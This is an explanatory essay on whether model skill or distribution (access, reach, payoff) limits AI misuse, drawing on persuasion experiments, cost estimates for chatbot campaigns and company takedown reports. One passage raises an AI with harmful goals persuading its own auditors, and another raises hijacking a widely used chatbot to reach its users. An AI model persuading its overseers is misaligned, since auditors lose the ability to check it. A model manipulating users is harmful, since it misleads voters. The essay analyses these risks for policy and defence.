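# Skill or distribution: what limits the harm from AI misuse

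## What it means for distribution to limit misuse

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. People have used AI to write propaganda, imitate a relative's voice in a phone scam and help break into computer networks, and many experts fear that someone will use it to help make a biological weapon. Discussion of these dangers usually starts with a model's capability, meaning how well it performs a task. But capability alone isn't enough to cause harm. A person who wants to do harm has to get a suitable model, produce something with it, get the product to a target, and turn the result into money, influence or damage. The attempt fails if any step fails, and if one step is much harder than the rest, making the other steps easier may help very little. Researchers disagree about which step is the hard one. Some think it is in distribution, the part of the process that carries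 misuse from a model to its effect.

In May 2023, for example, someone posted a fake, AI-generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon on Twitter. The image was crude, with fence bars that blurred into one another, and the local fire department soon helped expose it, but share prices still dipped. The account had a blue check, which once meant that Twitter had confirmed an account's identity, but by then almost anyone could buy one. The check made the post look like it came from a news organisation, and several verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers shared it.

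The hoaxer could have managed without AI. In *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, a June 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that an old photograph of a bombing might have worked, and that a digital artist could have made a more convincing picture in ten minutes. Even with a flawless image, the hoax would not have lasted much longer, because firefighters could go and look at the building. The hoaxer most needed an audience that trusted the account, which an image generator cannot provide.

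### The misuse chain

In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) divide the steps from a model to a harm into three stages, which they call the Misuse Chain. First, someone assembles the capabilities needed for the misuse. Then the misuse causes harm by some route, such as putting false content before readers. Finally, society responds, as when a court punishes the culprit or an agency changes its rules. They count only intentional harm as misuse, so the chain excludes accidents and incompetence.

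Many of the capabilities in the opening stage have nothing to do with AI. A computer model may propose a toxic molecule, but someone must still obtain the ingredients, make it and release it before it can poison anyone. Export controls under the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore apply mostly to chemicals and their precursors, and much less to information. An influence operation, a coordinated attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it, needs accounts that seem to belong to ordinary people. Platforms could make such accounts scarcer without changing any language model, by checking identity documents or charging a small subscription.

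One small case went through the whole chain. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to submit 1,001 comments when Idaho asked for the public's views on its Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance to people on low incomes. Officials took the comments seriously until the student revealed their source. Partly in response, the federal government added CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to block automated visitors, to its own comment portal. GPT-2 wrote poorly compared with later models, but its comments were good enough because the state accepted them and officials read them.

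Other researchers divide the chain differently. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein et al., 2023) lists four things a propagandist needs: a model that can write realistic text, reliable access to it, the means to spread what it writes, and a susceptible audience. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) adapts the "kill chain" that security specialists use to describe a cyberattack. Its version starts earlier, with the profiling of targets, and ends later, with the attempt to avoid identification. It also cautions that real campaigns need not pass through separate phases in order. The same caution applies to the other schemes, which list what a campaign requires but don't firmly establish the timing. A propagandist may post a message, watch how people react, rewrite it and post again within an afternoon.

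Where the hard step lies affects policy. Measures late in the chain can respond to what a person did with a model's output, so they tend to interfere less with legitimate users. Restrictions on capabilities are blunter, and Anderljung and Hazell would reserve them for cases where other measures fall short, the potential harm is high, and a well-targeted restriction is available.

### Access, reach and payoff

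The word "distribution" covers three separate things, and arguments about it often go wrong because the speakers have different ones in mind.

Access means whether a would-be misuser can get and use a sufficiently capable model. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can refuse customers or ban them. It has no such control over an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run without supervision. Even a slight obstacle to access can have an effect. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, journalists, influencers and political consultants. Indian fact-checkers told them that people made fewer voice clones with ElevenLabs' software after the company introduced a fee of one dollar a month. The fee was negligible, but paying it tied each user to a named account.

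Reach is the number of intended targets who encounter the output. *Beyond Release* (2025), a paper on how developers make AI systems available, distinguishes the distribution of a system from the distribution of content, and only the second is reach. For example, an open-weight model can be installed on a million laptops without increasing the number of people who read anyone's posts. Reach also matters outside propaganda, since a fraudulent email that a spam filter deletes reaches no one, however well a model wrote it.

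In the last step, the payoff, the misuser turns a success into money, political effect or physical damage. *Phishing and Money Mules* (Florêncio and Herley, 2016) shows how hard this can be in online bank fraud. A thief who has an account's password still has to get the money out, and in the United States banks can trace and reverse ordinary transfers. Criminals therefore recruit "money mules", often people who do not realise they are taking part in a crime. Suppose a thief moves $100 from a victim's account to a mule. The mule keeps $10 as commission and sends on $90 by a method that no bank can reverse, such as a wire transfer abroad. When the victim reports the theft, federal rules require the bank to reimburse the victim, and the bank takes the $100 back from the mule. The mule has then lost the $90 that the thief gained.

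The thief has therefore, strictly speaking, robbed the mule. The thief's income depends on how many mules will cooperate and how much each can send before a bank notices, and having more passwords changes neither number. Florêncio and Herley's figures describe American banking between 2007 and 2010, and criminals have since found other ways to move stolen money, including cryptocurrency. The example still shows why payoff should have its own term, separate from access and reach. An AI company's identity checks limit access and spam filters limit reach, while a bank's power to reverse a transfer limits payoff after the model has succeeded and the victim has fallen for the trick.

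### Where the claim comes from

The best-known statement of the distribution claim concerns the reach of political disinformation. In March 2023 someone leaked LLaMA, a language model that Meta had offered only to researchers who applied for it, and many experts expected a surge of scams and propaganda. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted this in *The LLaMA Is Out of the Bag*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They wrote that models only slightly less capable had been public for years, and that they knew of no documented case of malicious use apart from a research study. They agreed with the philosopher Seth Lazar's suggestion that the cost of producing lies is not what limits influence operations.

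They suspected that spam might be similar. The hard part of a spammer's work is finding the tiny fraction of people who will fall for the scam, not writing the email. An older paper had argued that spammers make their messages unpersuasive on purpose, so that the people who reply are unusually gullible. If so, a more eloquent first message could hinder the spammer by drawing replies from people who later see through the scam. But this argument is weaker once a model can also handle the correspondence, because false leads then take the spammer almost no effort.

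In the June essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that getting disinformation into people's feeds costs far more than creating it, and that generative AI does nothing to reduce that larger cost. In a short version for their newsletter, *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, they stated the claim without qualification: "the bottleneck has always been distributing disinformation, not generating it". They made a similar argument about phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or card details. Filters examine the sender and other data about a message as well as its wording, and browsers and operating systems block many attacks even after the recipient has clicked.

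Narayanan and Kapoor did not apply the argument to every kind of misuse. Fake intimate images hurt the person they depict even if few people see them, and a scammer with a cloned voice needs to reach only one relative or employee. In one of their examples, an employee sent €220,000 to a foreign bank account, believing the boss had authorised the transfer. They thought AI had made both kinds of misuse worse and that existing defences fell short.

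The 2023 case rested on examples and on an absence of reported misuse. Its main empirical support was that studies had detected no meaningful effect of Russian social media accounts on attitudes, polarisation or voting around the 2016 US election. That finding is weaker support for a limit on reach than it looks, because a null result on votes could mean that few people saw the posts or that many saw them and did not care. Narayanan and Kapoor did ask readers to watch for cases that would refute their view, and they revisited their prediction after the 2024 elections in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*.

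The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an evidence review by a large international panel, found no consensus on whether distribution is the key bottleneck for manipulation campaigns. It also notes that evidence is sparser for the later stages of such campaigns because researchers have studied them little, so the lack of evidence does not show that the campaigns fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives distribution costs, which are often larger than the cost of generating content, as one reason manipulation may be harder in the real world than in the laboratory.

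The most common objection is that cheap personalisation is a new ability. A commenter under the newsletter version called the bottleneck claim nonsensical because AI brings propaganda close to a separate, interactive message for every recipient. The commenter cited Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that sorted American voters into groups for targeted advertising in 2016, but gave no measurement of the sorting's effect. The objection does not depend on that example, however. Goldstein and colleagues also expected language models to make personalised content cheaper, and they thought one-on-one chatbots that compose propaganda in real time could be a new tactic. Narayanan and Kapoor had themselves written in the LLaMA post that personalised conversation, more than cheaper messages, was probably the biggest threat from language models in both disinformation and fraud.

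So the two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. A cost reduction is also hard to separate from a new ability. A government could always have paid people to argue with voters one by one, but the wages for a whole electorate would have been prohibitive, so in practice the tactic was unavailable. Whether personalisation works is a separate question, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence mixed. Some studies find that it increases persuasiveness by about 3 percentage points, while others find a small gain or none. A persuasive chatbot also does not solve the problem of reach by itself, because the target still has to enter the conversation and stay in it.

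Daepp and colleagues raise a different objection. They found that well-funded actors pay to get around the limits on reach. Political campaigns hired influencers, bought posts from "content farms", which build up online audiences and sell access to them, and messaged voters directly on encrypted apps. Fear of prosecution and a ruined reputation restrained Indian creators more than a lack of viewers did. Social context also limited the impact of what did circulate. Eve Chiu, head of the Taiwan FactCheck Center, knew that a video of a US senator supporting a Taiwanese party was fake because a real endorsement would have caused an outcry in the international press.

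Interviews like these are good evidence that people buy reach, but they don't measure how many minds the purchases changed. The existence of a market also doesn't show that reach is plentiful, since people pay for scarce things. Judging how plentiful it is requires knowing the price and how much the buyer gets for it.

### When a step binds

A rough formula helps to separate these claims:

harm ≈ people reached × conversion rate × damage per success

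The conversion rate is the share of people reached who do what the misuser wants, such as changing a vote or sending money. Because the formula only multiplies its factors, doubling any one of them, such as audience size or persuasiveness, doubles the harm. The formula therefore has no binding constraint, meaning a step that would raise the harm most if loosened, while loosening the other steps would add little.

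Some misuse may behave like this over a certain range. In 2018 researchers built SNAP_R, an automated system that sent phishing tweets tailored to each target. In the small experiment that Anderljung and Hazell describe, it sent them much faster than a human operator could, and a similar share of recipients clicked. If nothing else had limited the harm, it would have risen in proportion to the number of tweets.

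A step limits an operation only if it has a maximum or becomes very expensive to expand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operation publishes 1,000 posts, each seen by 50 people who have not seen the others, and persuades 1 viewer in 10,000. It reaches 50,000 people and persuades 5. A language model then lets the same staff write a hundred times as many posts. If the audience grew in proportion, the operation would persuade 500 people. But if total views could not pass 60,000, because the platform restricts new accounts or a limited number of people are interested in the subject, it would persuade at most 6 at the same rate.

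| Invented scenario | Posts | Views | Persuaded per 10,000 viewers | People persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 50,000 | 1 | 5 |
| Hundredfold posts, no ceiling | 100,000 | 5,000,000 | 1 | 500 |
| Hundredfold posts, ceiling of 60,000 views | 100,000 | 60,000 | 1 | 6 |
| Original posts, twice as persuasive | 1,000 | 50,000 | 2 | 10 |
| Hundredfold posts, ceiling, twice as persuasive | 100,000 | 60,000 | 2 | 12 |

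Under the ceiling, the hundredfold rise in output converts one extra person. Doubling the persuasiveness of the original posts converts five extra, because the conversion rate multiplies whatever audience the ceiling allows. A limit on reach therefore cancels the benefit of AI's volume but not of its quality. The personalisation objection has force here because Narayanan and Kapoor's cost argument is about making more content for an audience that stays the same size, whereas their critics are concerned with what happens to people already in that audience.

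Someone with money seldom faces a hard limit on reach, so the case where reach is expensive matters as much as the case where it is capped. Let *g* be the cost of generating enough content for a thousand people and *r* the cost of getting it in front of them. A budget *B* then reaches *B*/(*g* + *r*) thousand people. If AI makes content free, the same budget reaches *B*/*r* thousand, which is 1 + *g*/*r* times as many. With invented prices of $1 for content and $9 for distribution, $1,000 reaches 100,000 people before AI and about 111,000 after it. If the two prices are swapped, the audience grows from 100,000 to a million.

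In these terms, distribution is the bottleneck if *g* is small compared with *r*. That is plausible for a slogan or a doctored photograph, but much less so for spear phishing, in which an attacker studies one person and writes a message that seems to come from someone the target trusts. The research and writing take hours of labour and sending the email takes almost none, so automation could make a large difference. The size of that difference depends on the filters, which raise the real value of *r* by stopping messages the attacker has already produced.

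At the opposite extreme from the pure product, the steps work like sections of a pipe and the narrowest one sets the flow:

harm = damage per success × the smallest of *K*₁, *K*₂, …, *K*ₙ

Each *K* is the number of successes a month that one step could support if all the others had unlimited capacity. Florêncio and Herley describe bank fraud in nearly these terms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a gang steals 1,000 usable passwords a month and its mules can empty 20 accounts. Stealing 2,000 passwords would not increase its takings. A security campaign that cut thefts to 100 would not reduce them either, because that is still more than the mules can use. If the campaign cut thefts to 10, however, takings would halve and theft would become the limiting step. Florêncio and Herley likewise conclude that a small reduction in stolen accounts would not reduce real fraud until stolen accounts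 became the scarce item.

How much skill matters when distribution is limited depends on where the narrow step is in the chain. Skill at persuading viewers still helps when views are limited, but a limit at the payoff step wastes nearly all the skill that comes before it, because a better phishing email only yields more passwords that nobody can turn into money. The gang's only remaining use for skill is to pick richer victims, and even then the amount each mule can forward without alarming a bank limits the gain.

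The answer also varies with the person and over time, so a finding about what limits misuse holds only for particular misusers at a particular date. A state agency with money for influencers and a teenager with a new account face different values of *r*. Daepp and colleagues found that legal and reputational risks weigh much more on influencers than on troll groups that can replace their accounts. When the most limiting step becomes easier, the next most limiting step becomes the constraint.

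### Four tests for the binding step

Development economists have faced a similar problem for decades. Ghana expanded its schooling after 1970 while its income per person stagnated, and a government in that position wants to know whether a shortage of skills is holding the economy back. Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008) systematised a way of finding out in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*. According to Santos and Hani's *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, a binding constraint should produce four signs: the scarce factor has a high price, growth rises when there is more of it, firms try to get around the shortage, and businesses that need little of it do better than those that need a lot. Santos and Hani stress that skills are a binding constraint only if they are scarcer than the other things growth requires. With some adjustment, the same approach yields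 four questions about AI misuse.

*Does harm rise when only skill rises?* The ideal evidence would compare misusers who had the same accounts, budgets and targets, and differed only in the quality of their model. If their results were equal, skill would not be the limit. If those with better models did more harm, that would be weaker evidence that skill is the limit, because when harm is purely the product of several factors, it rises with each of them. Many persuasion experiments use forced exposure, in which researchers assign participants to receive a message they might never encounter or choose in ordinary life. These experiments can measure the conversion rate but not reach, because the researchers supply the audience. Outside the laboratory, models have become better, cheaper and easier to obtain at the same time, so a rise in harm after a new release may be due more to access than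 to skill.

One test of whether distribution limits misuse is whether harm falls when someone closes a channel. A channel is the route by which output reaches targets, such as a social platform, a phone network or the comment portal of a government agency. If a platform removes a network of accounts and the operation's audience disappears, reach was scarce. If the operators are back within a week with the same audience, that channel was not what limited them, although reach in general may still be hard to get. The effort they spend getting around the closure is evidence of how hard. The test requires a measure of harm, or at least of audience, because a count of deleted accounts shows only how much enforcement the platform has done.

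If a step could handle far more than it does, the limit lies at another step. A stockpile of stolen passwords with too few money mules to cash them in suggests that the limit is the payoff step, and thousands of unread posts suggest that it is reach. But the apparent stock may be worthless. Passwords go stale when customers change them, and a thousand near-identical posts may amount to one message that people have already ignored. A step's unused capacity is therefore the number of further successes it could support.

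*What do misusers pay most for?* The Growth Lab at Harvard University, where economists apply the diagnostic method to individual countries, notes that a binding constraint is usually scarce and therefore expensive. In the studies that Florêncio and Herley cite, stolen credentials sold for about 5 per cent or less of the money in the accounts, which suggests that getting into an account was worth little without a way to empty it. Prices should be compared by the cost per completed success, since a buyer may need fifty cheap passwords to find one that works. Low prices can also have another cause. Florêncio and Herley had earlier proposed that sellers in underground markets cheat so often that buyers will not pay much for anything.

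Misusers spend effort as well as money, and dishonest sellers cannot distort the evidence of where that effort goes. In 2007 PayPal, the online payment company, handled $12 billion in transactions, and 40 per cent of phishing sites targeted it. The four largest American investment firms together managed more than $4 trillion but drew less than 1 per cent of phishing attacks. Fidelity, one of the four, required only a username and password, while PayPal offered customers an optional security device. Phishers still preferred PayPal, and the most likely reason is that its customers used their accounts to send money to strangers, whereas Fidelity's customers mostly left their savings in place.

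## Political persuasion: convincing models and scarce audiences

Political persuasion is a good case for these tests because researchers have measured the skill itself in experiments with tens of thousands of people. Most of the experiments involve ordinary advocacy, such as arguing for or against a higher minimum wage, which is not misuse. But a covert campaign would rely on the same ability to change minds and have the same difficulty finding people to listen.

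In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller described persuasion as a two-step process. A voter must first receive a message, by coming across it and taking it in, and then accept it. The first step determines how many people a campaign reaches, and the second determines the share of them it persuades.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, pointed out that almost all research on AI persuasion had measured only acceptance, because it relied on forced exposure. In a typical experiment, researchers pay people to take a survey and randomly assign some of them to talk with a chatbot that argues for a policy. The others watch an unrelated video or chat about a neutral topic. If the groups' opinions then differ by more than chance would explain, the conversation caused the difference.

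### Models have overtaken human persuaders

At the end of 2024, chatbots were about as persuasive as people. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, 5,198 participants either watched an unrelated video, watched a teacher explain for three minutes why undocumented immigrants should qualify for the cheaper tuition that state colleges offer residents, or discussed that policy by text with a chatbot that argued for it. The chatbot ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The teacher and the chatbot each raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of the effect remained five weeks later. Whether the chatbot introduced itself as a human or an AI made no detectable difference. A second experiment compared a newer Claude model with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three policies, and the chatbot was again no more persuasive than the human material.

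Later models outperformed human campaign material. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven of them in experiments with 19,145 people. In August 2025, four models raised support for the same tuition policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. Grok 4, the weakest of the four, raised it by 18.8. The models also did better at arguing against a higher minimum wage, by 13.6 points to 5.9, but that comparison is less reliable because a technical fault left the campaign video blank. The researchers instead used the human figure from their earlier work, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. Their November experiment covered newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, but had no human comparison.

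The newer chatbots also wrote more, producing 614 words in a typical conversation in August 2025, compared with 281 in the second of the earlier experiments. This may be part of the explanation, because other work has linked persuasiveness to the amount of information in a conversation. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. A conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Telling the models to supply facts and evidence made them 27 per cent more persuasive than just telling them to persuade, and the strategies that produced the most checkable claims tended to change opinions most. Tailoring the argument to the individual, the cheap personalisation that worried Narayanan and Kapoor's critics, added less than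 half a percentage point on average.

The instruction to supply facts does not help every model. Chen, Kalla and Le used the same wording and found no overall benefit. With GPT-4.1, the instruction reduced the effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

Models faced their toughest human competition in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, reported in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The 6,923 participants held 18,978 text conversations without knowing whether their partner was a person or a model. In the first three experiments, they rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four of these debaters were world champions. They chose the issues, researched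 them in advance for pay and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Opinion shift they caused (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey participants | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
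| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 16 hours of research, plus practice against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' pace and length, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

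The contest rules favoured fast writers. The researchers disabled copying and pasting and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply, so the persuaders could not use the prepared answers that a campaign would give its staff. Part of the models' lead might therefore disappear against a well-organised phone bank or texting team. But the lead extended beyond opinions to donations. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Each asked participants to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence.

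When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A persuader who wants to influence an election would therefore have to persuade people shortly before they vote or talk to them repeatedly, and both make it harder to reach enough people.

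Voters may be harder to persuade in presidential elections than on policy questions. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes an experiment with more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The 3.9-point shift is still about four times the effect of advertisements that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

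### What it costs to persuade a voter

In their 2025 paper, Chen and colleagues also estimated the cost of getting people to talk with their chatbot, a step that forced exposure leaves out. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements and got 55 conversations in which the user typed at least one message. The advertisements cost $3.63 per conversation and running the model cost another 5 cents, for a total of $3.68. The researchers assumed that each conversation would have the same lasting effect as in their survey, about 5 percentage points, or one new supporter for every 20 conversations. On that assumption, each new supporter would cost about $74.

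Almost 99 per cent of this money was spent on getting people to the chatbot. If the model had been free, a conversation would have cost $3.63 instead of $3.68. The audience was the scarce item here, judged by what a persuader has to spend most on.

Two other methods were cheaper. When the advertisement offered a $1 reward, a conversation cost $2.64 and a new supporter cost $53. On Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, the figures were $2.39 and $48. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the later journal version gives a range of $48 to $75 per new supporter.

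For comparison, the researchers priced unskippable YouTube advertisements, which political consultants told them cost about $50 per thousand views in the 2024 election season. People at home pay less attention than survey participants told to concentrate, so the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the laboratory effect would remain, and used the lowest answer, 1 per cent. That reduces the 5-point effect to 0.05 points, or one new supporter for every 2,000 views, at a cost of $100.

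On these figures the chatbot is cheaper, but that depends on the assumption that advertisements keep only 1 per cent of their laboratory effect. The median expert estimated 14 per cent, which would mean one new supporter for about every 143 views, at a cost of roughly $7. Advertisements are cheaper than all three chatbot methods if they keep slightly more than 2 per cent. The assumed price of advertising matters too. Google's own data suggested $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views, which would lower the cost of a new supporter to between $5 and $16 even if only 1 per cent of the effect survived.

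| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per new supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement with $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| Video, keeping 1% of its laboratory effect | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Video, keeping 14% of its laboratory effect | $0.05 | 0.7 | $7 |
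| Chatbot, Meta advertisement, model 1.5 times as persuasive | $3.68 | 7.5 | $49 |

The researchers called their 1 per cent figure conservative, and they had reason to be pessimistic about campaign advertising, which often has minimal effects and which experts tend to overrate. But a low estimate for advertisements makes the chatbot look better by comparison, and they did not discount the chatbot's effect. Some difference in treatment is fair, because a person typing replies must be paying some attention. Still, the people who came from Meta engaged less with the chatbot than the Prolific participants did, and the $74 figure counts someone who typed one message and left as a full conversation. If chatbots kept only half of their laboratory effect, that figure would double.

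Cost per supporter also leaves out how many supporters are available at that price. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement with the $1 reward, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages, or fewer than 1 in 100. At the same rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, would lead to about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. These figures may be too high, because a university ran the advertisements and people tend to respond better to universities than to other sponsors. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to every one of them would yield about 5,500 votes. YouTube estimated that a month-long advertising campaign would reach 42 million viewers, which would yield 21,000 votes on the 1 per cent assumption and nearly 300,000 on the 14 per cent one.

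As in the invented example of posts with a ceiling on views, a more persuasive model would win more votes, but only from the same small audience. In the 2026 experiment on tuition, chatbots were about 1.5 times as persuasive as the campaign video. If a new model improved on the 5-point effect by the same proportion, the cost of a new supporter through the first Meta advertisement would fall from $74 to $49, and the 57,000 votes would become about 86,000. The number of conversations would stay at 1.1 million, because people decide whether to click before they find out how persuasive the chatbot is.

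### Exposure and persuasiveness

Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, observes that the most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely more persuasive than average ones by such a large factor. An ordinary message that reaches a huge audience therefore usually has more effect than a highly persuasive one that reaches an ordinary audience.

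In the 2026 contests, the models were less than three times as persuasive as untrained members of the public. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that combining the most effective model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination they tested. They estimated that using ten times as much computing to train a model would add about 1.6 points. These gains are useful to a persuader, but the Meta advertisement lost more than 99 per cent of its audience before the conversation began in earnest. Raising the share who took part from 1 in 100 to 5 in 100 would have a larger effect than any improvement in persuasiveness that these researchers measured.

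The argument is less secure when it compares different kinds of message. Under Chen and colleagues' assumptions, a chatbot conversation has 100 times the effect of one video view, or seven times using the experts' median. A persuader who switches from advertisements to conversations might therefore gain a great deal per person. Much of that gap comes from differences in attention. The video's effect is discounted because some viewers look away or think about something else, which in Zaller's terms means that they never fully received the message. A conversation requires attention, which is probably also why so few people start one.

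Hackenburg and colleagues call this a critical bottleneck because long conversations full of information work best, but it is unclear whether people will put up with them outside a survey. Their own participants could leave after two turns and keep their fee, yet they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. They had already signed up for a paid study, though, so this is better evidence that people will stay in a conversation than that they will start one. The Meta figures also suggest that getting people to start is harder than getting them to continue. Only 102 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement with the reward typed anything, but 73 of those 102 typed a second message.

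Audience size varies enormously, but much of the variation comes from luck, fame or money, and a group with none of these cannot easily reach a hundred times as many people. It can, however, switch to a better model in an afternoon. Improving its skill may therefore be the most useful thing such a group can do, even though a larger audience would help far more.

A small audience may be enough to swing a close election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. That is about a tenth of the 5,500 votes that Chen and colleagues thought they could win on Prolific. But Prolific's users are scattered across the country, and a persuader would need to know in advance which state would be close and find enough persuadable people there. The other side could also use a chatbot, and if both campaigns' models were equally good, their effects might largely cancel out.

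Reach matters even less when a few people make the decision. Judges, jurors and members of legislative committees often have a duty to listen. Their exposure is forced, as it is in the laboratory, so the experimental results may apply better to them than to the general public. Hackenburg and colleagues mention courtrooms among the contests that persuasive AI could disturb. They also suggest that an AI system with harmful goals could persuade its own auditors. The evidence for both cases is weaker than the evidence on policy opinions. The experiments paired strangers who typed to each other about issues on which participants had nothing to lose, whereas a judge hears from both sides.

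A persuader could also avoid the recruitment problem by taking over a chatbot that people already use. The leading chatbots together had an estimated 121 million daily users in March 2025. Chen, Kalla and Le consider such a takeover a serious danger because people increasingly ask chatbots about politics and elections. The audience would already exist, so the difficult step would be gaining control of the system.

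### Evidence from real campaigns

Very little of this research comes from campaigns. The best evidence still comes from studies in which people are paid to talk to a chatbot, as the Oxford researcher Felix Simon notes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He considers it difficult to get someone's attention and harder still to change an existing view. The second difficulty concerns acceptance, so Simon does not treat distribution as the only limit. His claim about existing views also fits poorly with the experiments, in which the models did change such views, at least for a while.

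Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, likewise expect AI to reinforce people's existing habits more than it transforms them. They predict that most people will keep consuming little political news however widely AI spreads, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve at scale. The figures from Meta support the first prediction.

Campaigns can use AI to exchange text messages with voters cheaply and around the clock, without waiting for them to click on an advertisement. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a case study that the company Convos published about a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, but a vendor's account of its own product is weak evidence that it changed votes. Independent evidence may take time to appear. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* warns that the most important uses of AI in the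 2026 midterm elections may not become known until 2027 or later.

A campaign could test this by offering a chatbot to a random selection of voters and comparing everyone who received the offer, including the many who ignored it, with everyone who did not. Based on Chen and colleagues' figures, this would probably be hard. If 73 of every 8,253 people talk to the chatbot and the conversation shifts their support by 5 points, the average effect on everyone who saw the offer is about 0.04 percentage points. That is close to the effect of a video advertisement on the most pessimistic assumption. A trial would need millions of voters to distinguish an effect this small from zero, so a smaller study could easily miss a chatbot that won tens of thousands of votes nationally.

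## What takedown reports show about the reach of influence operations

Outsiders can't run trials on covert campaigns, so most public evidence on how influence operations use AI comes from takedown reports, in which a company describes accounts it has banned and estimates how far their material spread. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI reported on more than 40 networks, including scams and hacking as well as propaganda (*Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 2025). In most of the propaganda cases, the AI-written posts had few readers. The exceptions mainly used accounts or news outlets that already had an audience.

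### How investigators build a takedown report

An investigation often begins with a tip. In 2024 Meta published technical details of a Russian network on Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI used them to find ChatGPT accounts belonging to the same operation, which it describes in *Operation “Stop News”* (2024). Investigators then read the users' prompts and the model's replies. The language of the prompts and the hours of activity suggest where the users are, even if they hide their location with a VPN. Investigators also search the web for the model's exact sentences. A match links the ChatGPT account to a website or social media profile, where they can count followers, views and comments. Finally, the company bans the accounts and may share what it has learned with platforms and the authorities.

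A model provider can read an operation's internal documents, which a social platform seldom sees. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The status report named the campaign's hashtags, so OpenAI could search for them.

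The search also showed that a model provider can see only part of a campaign. OpenAI found YouTube videos with no more than four views and a cartoon that 108 people had seen. But the user had recorded that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, and only the platforms know what those accounts posted and who saw it. They also have login records that can link accounts. In another case, OpenAI found its model's text on X and Telegram but could not establish how the text got from the ChatGPT user to the accounts that posted it.

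The operators' own paperwork can also mislead, because they write it to impress their superiors. OpenAI told NPR that Russian operators took credit in 2026 for events they had not caused (*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026).

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates most of its influence cases on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020 while at Graphika, a company that studies online networks. He later joined OpenAI as an investigator.

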